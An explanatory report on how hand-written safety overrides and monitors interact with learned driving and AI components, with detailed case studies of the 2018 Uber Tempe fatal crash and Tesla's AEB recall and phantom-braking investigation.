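# Accidents at the boundary between hard-coded overrides and learned policies

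## How fixed rules and learned components share control

Many automated systems combine hand-written rules with models trained on data. In a self-driving car, a trained model may propose the path for the next few seconds, while a hand-written rule applies the brakes if that path leads into an obstacle. In a chatbot, a language model writes the answer and a separate rule can withhold it. A software agent is a model that operates a computer by issuing commands, and fixed rules usually limit which commands the computer will run.

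A learned policy is a component, trained on data, that chooses actions or outputs. Learned components are trained models that only supply information for that choice, for example by recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. A hard-coded override is a fixed rule, written by engineers, that blocks, replaces or stops what the rest of the system would do. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set conditions. With driver assistance, a human remains responsible for the driving.

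### Why learned policies come with fixed rules

Engineers cannot check a learned policy the way they check ordinary software, because nobody has written down what a neural network should do for every input. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control*, their proposed safety architecture for autonomous cars, that developers use machine learning for perception because no such specification exists. Formal proof takes a lot of work even for conventional code. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

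Test driving also has limits. According to a figure used by Jackson and colleagues, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. Any change to the code undermines the evidence from earlier miles. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, is approaching that distance, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), but it continually retrains its software.

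Neural networks also have weaknesses that simple controllers lack. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) treats the networks as untrustworthy by definition. A network can misjudge objects that were absent from its training data, and a small malicious change to its input can make it give a wrong output with high confidence. The hardware that speeds networks up also makes their response times vary, which matters when a vehicle is moving.

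*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes run-time assurance, a design in which a simpler, checked component monitors a complex main controller during operation and takes over before the system breaks a safety limit. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs on the simpler component, which does not get harder to verify when the main controller grows or changes. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

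Companies still use this approach with larger driving models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its generative model produces. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, gave as a reason that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". NVIDIA, which supplies driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs an end-to-end model (one that learns every step from sensor data to driving decisions) alongside what it calls a "classical safety stack".

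### Monitor, arbiter and fallback

The standard pattern is the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performance controller that engineers do not fully trust with a simple controller that they do, and adds a rule for switching between them. Let x be the state of the system (its position, speed and surroundings), u_L the action that the learned policy proposes and u_F the fallback action. The action u that the system carries out is then:

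> u = u_L, if the monitor accepts x
>
> u = u_F, otherwise

The monitor determines whether the condition for an override holds. It might compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with a minimum, and some designs also examine the proposed action or the network's uncertainty. The monitor has to trigger the override early enough for the fallback to prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but can no longer stop in time.

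A monitor may itself rely on learned components. Waymo calls its validation layer both "AI-based" and a "hard backstop". According to the company, the layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Waymo does not specify which checks are hand-written and which are trained, and many other companies omit this detail when describing their driving software.

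The arbiter selects which command the system carries out when components propose different ones. In the formula it is a switch between two commands, but real systems often have more candidates. The system in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) ranks the possible manoeuvres and runs each proposed command through a verifier until one passes. If none does, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, which skips verification so that some command is always available. In one simulated test, the researchers deliberately made a lane-change behaviour too optimistic. The car changed lanes and crashed without the verifier, but with it the car stayed in its lane until the other vehicle had passed. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that the system's safety then depends mainly on the verifier's assumptions.

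Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, uses three subsystems. A "Primary" proposes an action, a "Guardian" checks whether the proposal is valid, and a "Fallback" supplies an alternative if it is not. The alternative comes from a second full driving system, whereas many other designs stop the vehicle.

A fallback is what a system does when its normal behaviour is rejected or unavailable, such as braking, pulling over or, for a chatbot, refusing. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most familiar override that uses braking as its fallback. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes AEB as a system that uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes automatically.

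An ADS with nobody at the wheel needs to be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop after a fault or crash. This stopped state is called the minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, says that its form depends on the fault and the location. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might stop at once. Despite its name, the minimal risk condition need not be the least risky option available. A commentary published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous.

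Any transfer of control between a learned policy, a fixed rule and a human is a handover. After a takeover, control has to be returned, and the return deserves as much design work as the takeover. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses one decision module for both, which restores the high-performance controller only when the system is safe and stable. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the triggering condition clears, from latched designs, which wait for a separate release condition. That condition may be a fixed time, a particular state or a human's approval.

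An unlatched system can switch rapidly between controllers when it is near the threshold, and Nesti and colleagues warn that this can make the system unstable. One remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the thresholds for taking control and returning it. Handing control to a human creates a different problem, because people become less vigilant when they supervise a machine for long periods.

### Five ways the arrangement fails

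The examples below are invented.

- Missed activation: the override does not act when there is danger. A chatbot's filter blocks a dangerous request in English and passes the same request in Welsh.
- False activation: the override acts when there is no danger. A delivery robot stops dead in the middle of a road because a plastic bag blows past.
- Wrong fallback: the monitor correctly detects a problem and the response makes matters worse. A car with a failed camera stops on a railway crossing.
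- Conflicting commands with no agreed priority: one function steers left around a cyclist, another steers right to stay in lane, and the car carries straight on.
- Bad transfer or return of control: a factory robot halts for a worker and restarts when the worker bends down out of the sensor's view.

A more accurate monitor reduces missed and false activations, but it does little about a car that stops in the wrong place or two functions that conflict. Engineers have to settle those questions in the design. For example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. It must therefore stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it. Hobbs and colleagues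 report that this ordering proved critical to the system's acceptance.

### Shared perception

A hand-written rule such as "brake if an obstacle is closer than ten metres" usually depends on a trained network to detect obstacles. If that network misses a pedestrian, the learned policy plans a path through the pedestrian and the rule does not trigger. Jackson and colleagues identify this as the weak point of the Simplex pattern when applied to cars, because the controller and its simple, trusted counterpart both depend on the same interpretation of the sensor data.

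The problem persists in systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers now adapt for driving and robotics. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions still affect the explicit scene description that the rules use. They recommend that perception components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so later stages do not treat a guess as a fact.

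The reliability of Mobileye's three-part design depends on its subsystems failing independently. According to Mobileye's theorem, if each subsystem fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combined system has an error of order ε². If ε is one in a thousand, that means a few errors in a million. If one blind spot makes all three fail together, the error returns to one in a thousand, the same as for a single subsystem. To keep failures independent, Mobileye builds one perception subsystem on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar.

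It is less clear how often joint failures matter in practice. In simulations reported in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), joint failures added little to accident risk compared with failures of the driving policy, which the researchers treated as including safety monitors. But the runs behind this result assumed that perception misses at most one hazard in 10,000, a rate the researchers describe as very good.

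Jackson and colleagues explain why they abandoned the idea of giving the monitor its own, simpler perception. A monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary and catch a wide range of dangers, but these aims conflict in falling snow. A monitor that treats snowflakes as obstacles brakes unnecessarily, and one that filters them out crudely may also discard a real obstacle. A filter sophisticated enough to tell them apart is hard to verify. They instead require the main system to submit selected, signed sensor readings as evidence that its proposed action is safe, so the monitor only has to check that evidence. Their case study applied this approach to lidar-based obstacle detection.

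### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare and checks are frequent. The following figures are illustrative and assume that the checks are independent. A car averages 30 miles per hour and its monitor looks for an imminent collision ten times a second. Driving 10,000 miles takes about 333 hours, or 1.2 million seconds, which gives 12 million checks. Suppose each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false positive, and one real emergency occurs in the 10,000 miles:

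> 12,000,000 checks × 1/1,000,000 = 12 false alarms for 1 real emergency

If the monitor catches every real emergency, only one activation in thirteen is justified. Reducing false alarms to one per real emergency would require an error rate of one in 12 million checks.

In practice, successive checks are correlated. Two camera frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused an error in one will probably cause an error in the next. The twelve errors would then bunch into fewer, longer episodes. Correlation also weakens the simplest remedy, waiting for a second check to agree. If checks were independent, a given pair would both be wrong only once in a trillion, and a delay of a tenth of a second would eliminate nearly all false alarms. Because they are correlated, the designer has to wait longer for a doubtful detection to clear, and a vehicle at 30 miles per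 hour travels 44 feet during each second of waiting.

Waiting is still very tempting, because in this example a false alarm occurs about every 830 miles, and each one jolts the passengers and risks a rear-end collision, while an emergency in which a delay would cause a crash may be thousands of miles away. Adding sensors can make unnecessary braking more frequent. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* reports that braking whenever any one of a car's three sensors triggers it triples the probability of unnecessary braking.

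Designers can also restrict the override to fewer situations or switch it off, and users may do the same. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot indicated that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Engineers responded by measuring how late pilots themselves would pull up, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. This delay also relied on a recovery manoeuvre that engineers had verified in advance. Uber, too, had held back emergency braking in the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

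## Uber in Tempe, 2018: emergency braking held back

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an automated driving system (ADS) still under development. It hit her at 39 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. An Uber employee, whom the company called a vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system.

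The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software handled the last seconds. The final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds the operator's conduct, tests of Volvo's brakes and the official findings. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but the ADS never braked hard.

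### Detected, but never in the way

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and from its tracking history, meaning its past positions. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could project a path from their movement for as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

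Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. The NTSB's timeline contains several such changes:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (by lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
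| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software at times treated her as a stationary object in the next lane or a bicycle keeping to that lane, neither of which would be an obstacle. Her past positions would have shown her sideways movement under any label, but the software discarded them each time it relabeled her.

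It was foreseeable that someone would cross there. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the operators' training covered such encounters. But the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block.

The NTSB does not specify whether Uber trained or hand-coded each part of the ADS. Developers generally use trained networks to classify objects in sensor data, so a learned component probably produced the changing labels. The rule that dropped the history looks like an engineering decision, as do the braking limits, which were fixed numbers.

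With 1.5 seconds left, the ADS planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. At 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, so the plan no longer worked and the software recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, so a low jerk limit makes the brakes come on gradually.

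In an emergency, the ADS held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber called this action suppression. In this crash, the second ended 0.2 seconds before impact, with Herzberg still in the way. The ADS then sounded an alert and started a plan to slow the car gradually, but a communication delay leaves it unclear whether that plan took effect. Until then the car had slowed only for a planned right turn at the next intersection. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

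### Three decisions that news accounts merged

In May 2018 KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the car did not slow down because its "built-in emergency braking feature was disabled". It said Uber had done this to avoid erratic driving. That account combines the disabling of Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking with limits inside Uber's software, and Uber had different reasons for each.

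Volvo's City Safety system could warn the driver and brake for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Using access that Volvo gave it, Uber had City Safety switch off automatically whenever the ADS was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals, and the car's brake module could not prioritize between braking commands from Volvo's AEB and Uber's ADS. In the terms used above, the car had two monitors and no arbiter, and Uber resolved the conflict by disabling one monitor. Federal standards did not require AEB at the time, so disabling it broke no rule.

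The one-second delay was in Uber's own braking system. Uber said it had introduced action suppression because it feared that the ADS would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. The concern was reasonable, given how rare real emergencies are. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these collisions. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development.

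Uber also decided that the ADS would not brake hard just to soften a crash. After the one-second delay, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded the alert and slowed gradually. Braking would therefore drop from the full permitted level to almost none just past the point where the car could still avoid a collision. Neither NTSB document records a separate reason for this rule, but Uber was counting on the operator in both cases.

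IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published in November 2019, wrongly stated that action suppression alerted the operator at the same time as it held back the brakes. According to the final report, the operator received no alert when suppression began, although Uber's design gave her one second from that point to take over.

### The last 1.2 seconds in numbers

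How much speed could the car have lost if it had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency? It was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Under the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, braking would have grown steadily from zero and reached 6 m/s² after 1.2 seconds, still below the 7 m/s² ceiling:

> speed lost = ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph

After the crash Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. If the 7 m/s² ceiling stayed in place, the brakes would have reached it in 0.35 seconds and held it for the remaining 0.85 seconds:

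> speed lost = ½ × 20 × 0.35² + 7 × 0.85 ≈ 7.2 m/s, or about 16 mph

These figures understate the benefit, because braking also delays the car's arrival, which gives it more time to brake. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Under the old jerk limit, it would have covered that distance in 1.23 seconds and arrived at about 35 mph. Under the new limit, it would have taken 1.45 seconds and arrived at about 23 mph. Herzberg could have walked roughly another foot in the extra 0.22 seconds, which was probably not enough to clear the car. But pedestrians survive impacts at 23 mph far more often than impacts at 39 mph.

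The same arithmetic shows how Uber's decisions depended on one another:

| Design | Approximate speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| As it was | 39 mph |
| Braking to soften a crash allowed, one-second delay kept | 39 mph |
| Delay removed, no braking merely to soften a crash | 39 mph |
| Both restrictions removed, jerk limit 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Both restrictions removed, jerk limit 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |

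With the delay in place, only 0.2 seconds remained for braking, and under a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ the car could slow by only 0.1 m/s in that time. Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because the software would have judged the crash unavoidable one second sooner and still not braked hard. Removing both the delay and the restriction on hard braking in unavoidable crashes would have reduced the speed by only a few miles per hour if the low jerk limit had remained. All these estimates assume the car was not yet braking, but it was already slowing gently for its turn, which would lower the last two figures by 1 to 4 mph.

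The crash was "unavoidable" only within the limits that Uber had set. Police measured the car's hardest braking on that stretch of road at an average of 0.92 g. At that rate it would need about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, slightly less than the 22 metres it had. Under Uber's limits it needed about 40. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, the car would have reached Herzberg at about 11 mph. The NTSB more cautiously estimated that a driver would have had to brake at least two seconds or so before impact to stop in time.

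### What Volvo's AEB might have done

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle based on video from the car. In the results the NTSB published, the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

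These results warrant some caution. Volvo was assessing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed when the AEB would have activated. According to the NTSB, the system could reduce speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. Slowing from over 43 mph to under 10 requires a reduction of more than 33 mph, and the NTSB does not explain the difference.

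Outside tests support the conclusion that Volvo's AEB would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, and the car avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph. The general conclusion is therefore better supported than the precise figure of 17 in 20.

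The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. In some respects, Uber's ADS was worse at avoiding collisions than City Safety, the system it replaced. The ADS limited braking to less than the car could achieve and, unlike City Safety, did not brake hard to reduce the severity of an impact.

### The operator as the fallback

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, operators had to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake at all times. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

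Until autumn 2017, two people shared this work. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside and took notes on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made note-taking simpler, and gave both jobs to one person. The company called this an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. The Tempe operator switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

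On the night of the crash, the operator did not do the job Uber had assigned her. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

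An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards the site could see a colleague in dark clothing similar to Herzberg's from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

That calculation assumes a driver who was watching the road and did not need an alert from the ADS. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are more likely to miss a failure when a system rarely fails. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Every Uber test car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence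 that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

### The official cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works). It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. At the time, Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to operational safety.

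The NTSB also named as factors the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk. It noted that the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment.

The NTSB found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable and switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking had each increased the risk of testing on public roads. The statement of probable cause starts with the operator and does not name the braking design. NTSB investigations do not assign blame, however, and this omission does not mean that the design was sound.

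### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. An internal audit recommended, among other things, an independent system that would brake automatically when a collision was imminent. The company resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

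Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on while the ADS was driving. To make this possible, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a scheme for deciding which system takes priority when both command braking. The NTSB says that priority depends on the circumstances but does not describe the rules. Obeying whichever system brakes harder would be simple, but it would expose the car to false alarms from both. The two obstacles that had justified switching off Volvo's AEB took about nine months to overcome, while Uber was not testing on public roads.

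Uber first shortened action suppression in its own software and then removed it. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and let the ADS brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash as well as to prevent one. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block.

Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. This is encouraging, but the tests were run at 25 mph or less, whereas the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph. At higher speeds the software has to judge objects from further away, and an unnecessary stop is more dangerous. Uber had also improved other parts of the software, so its report does not show that the original system could have done without the delay. False activations also led Tesla to temporarily switch off AEB on some cars.

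### How far to trust Uber's replay

When NTSB investigators asked Uber what difference its changes would have made, the company ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version detected Herzberg and classified her as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross the car's path and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which would have prevented the crash.

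The result is plausible. Uber used real recordings, and until the simulated car starts to brake, its sensors would have picked up the same scene as on the night of the crash. After that, the recording no longer matches the car's position, so the simulation has to generate what happens next. This matters little here because, with four seconds left, the car could have stopped by braking at around 2.6 m/s², little more than a third of Uber's maximum.

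The replay is much weaker evidence that the new software was safe. Uber ran the test and reported the outcome, and the NTSB describes no independent repetition. The engineers had known about this crash for months and had changed the software in response to it, so success on the same scene is little evidence of how the software would handle a different pedestrian on a different road. The NTSB does not say whether Uber had used the crash data during development. The September version also contained changes beyond those that Uber described to investigators, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one change. Replaying a single real emergency also cannot measure false alarms, which were the reason for action suppression.

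The replay also did not test the new emergency braking, because the updated software recognised Herzberg early enough for ordinary braking to suffice. The replay therefore supports the view that better classification and prediction would have prevented the crash, but it does not show how the revised override would perform when perception fails until the last second. Volvo's simulation addressed that situation more directly, and Thatcham's track test provided an outside check.

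### The recommendations and what became of them

The NTSB made six recommendations, none of which set requirements for emergency braking. In two, it asked NHTSA to require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. In two more, it asked Arizona to require an application from each developer, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

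NHTSA declined to make the reports mandatory. NHTSA (2020) told the NTSB that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that the voluntary approach was the quickest way to achieve transparency. The NTSB had already found that approach inadequate. Only 16 developers had submitted a report by the time of the NTSB's investigation, while 62 held a testing permit in California alone.

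The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to the motor vehicle administrators as closed in December 2020 and the one to Uber as closed in April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving group. It does not list the four recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona as closed. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* notes that there are still no federal risk-management requirements for testing automated vehicles on public roads. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road.

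## Phantom braking: stops with nothing in the road

Drivers use "phantom braking" for any sudden slowdown with no visible cause, so the term covers faults in quite different parts of a car. In October 2021 a Tesla software update caused automatic emergency braking (AEB) to activate when no collision was imminent, and Tesla recalled 11,704 cars. Four months later NHTSA began investigating complaints of sudden slowdowns in Teslas running on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, or on the more capable Autopilot and Full Self-Driving functions. The agency describes those slowdowns as separate from AEB.

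AEB is an override, so braking for nothing is a false activation in the strict sense. Cruise control routinely speeds up and slows down, so when it slows for nothing, the error may be in its ordinary speed control, with no override involved.

### How a chip fault reached the brakes

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), the form that manufacturers file with NHTSA for a recall, traces the AEB fault through five steps:

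1. A parked car is in Sentry Mode, which watches its surroundings, or in Summon Standby Mode, which keeps it ready for a remote command. One of its two onboard chips is asleep to save power.
2. The car wakes up, and an error in the new firmware breaks communication between the chips.
3. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip run less consistently than they should.
4. When other vehicles are nearby, the networks sometimes report negative velocities for them.
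5. The collision warning sounds, the AEB brakes, or both.

Tesla does not give the exact condition that triggers its AEB, but such systems generally estimate the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 40 metres apart. The gap is not closing, so there is no collision to predict. If a network briefly reports that the car in front is moving backwards at 5 m/s, the closing speed becomes 35 m/s:

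> 40 m ÷ 35 m/s ≈ 1.1 seconds to collision

Almost any AEB would brake at that point, and given those numbers it should. The braking rule could have been sound, but it relied on information from learned components, which a fault in conventional software had disturbed.

Tesla released the firmware late on Saturday 23 October 2021 to drivers with early access to a test version of Full Self-Driving. Reports of false warnings and braking arrived the next morning. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it disabled collision warning and AEB, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a correction. They tested it overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning and turned the two functions back on in cars that had installed it. When Tesla filed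 the recall on 29 October, all but 17 cars had the correction. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

Disabling AEB left drivers without its protection, but leaving it on meant that the brakes might come on at any moment in traffic. If every recalled car had driven 30 miles without AEB, the fleet would have covered about 350,000 miles. American drivers have very roughly one police-reported crash of any kind in that distance, and AEB would prevent only some of those crashes. The decision to disable it looks reasonable, mainly because it lasted about a day. Uber, by contrast, had disabled Volvo's AEB whenever its own system was driving. Tesla does not mention telling owners that their cars had temporarily lost AEB, although a driver who was counting on it would have wanted to know.

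### Slowdowns under cruise control

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened its investigation, PE22-002, into Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It had received 354 complaints in the previous nine months, according to the *ODI Resume* (2022), a summary by its Office of Defects Investigation. Owners wrote that their cars braked at highway speed without warning, at random and often several times in one drive.

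The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) contains the final figures:

| Measure | Figure at closing |
|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 695,000 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 |
| Reports held by Tesla | 25,731 |
| All reports, without duplicates | 25,900 |
| Typical loss of speed | 10–20 mph in 1–3 seconds |
| Collisions identified | None |
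| Incidents reported in 2024, 2025 and 2026 to date | 45, 19 and 3 |

In a typical complaint, the driver was on a fast road in sunshine, with shadows on the road surface and no vehicle ahead in the lane. The driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

NHTSA distinguishes these events from AEB because they did not happen when cruise control and Autopilot were off, whereas AEB stays active either way, and because AEB sounds and displays a collision warning when it acts. The agency had distinguished the two less clearly during the investigation. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), a letter to Tesla, it included AEB "as relevant" among the systems under investigation, listed unnecessary emergency braking as one form of the alleged defect, and asked Tesla to state for each incident whether AEB had activated.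 The closing summary does not give those answers, so some of the complaints may have concerned AEB.

The slowdowns were real. The same letter refers to 148 video clips of "false positive" slowdowns, from one of the investigations Tesla had described to NHTSA. The agency asked how hard the cars had braked in each clip, which matters because the typical range in the closing summary is so wide. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is gentle braking, at about 0.15 g. Losing 20 mph in one second takes about 0.9 g, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

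### Radar and publicity

In mid-2021 Tesla switched these models from a combination of radar and cameras to cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" that change. Removing radar could plausibly cause phantom braking because radar measures distance and relative speed directly, while a camera system has to infer both from images. A dark shadow across the road can look like an object in an image, but it reflects no radar signal.

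That does not yet demonstrate a cause. Radar also produces false alarms, for example from metal signs and bridges, and Tesla was changing its software throughout this period. NHTSA has not published the most useful comparison, which would be between similar cars with and without radar, on the same roads and with equally mature software. Nor does it say whether the error lay in a trained network or in a fixed rule for choosing the car's speed. In February and March 2022 Tesla released two firmware updates aimed at unexpected deceleration, and reports later fell to a handful a year. If the updates caused that drop, the slowdowns were not an inevitable result of relying on cameras alone.

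Complaint counts are poor evidence of how often the cars braked with nothing in the road. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with the AEB recall, the opening of its investigation and media coverage. It had received 99 by the end of 2021 and 314 by the day it opened the case. (The opening summary gives 354 for the same day, and the agency does not explain the difference.) If the yearly incident figures also refer to complaints sent to NHTSA, some 760 to 800 of the 1,182 arrived between the opening of the case and the end of 2023, when owners had a name for the problem and a place to report it.

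Publicity can produce complaints about trivial events, but it can also prompt genuine ones that owners would not otherwise have filed. Tesla held about 22 reports for every complaint that reached NHTSA. Later, owners may have stopped reporting because the braking had stopped or because they had become used to it. A rate per mile driven would distinguish these explanations, but the closing summary does not give one.

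Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation because of the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. The agency also wrote that the closure did not rule out a safety-related defect, and it reserved the right to act again.

### Why a needless slowdown often ends without a crash

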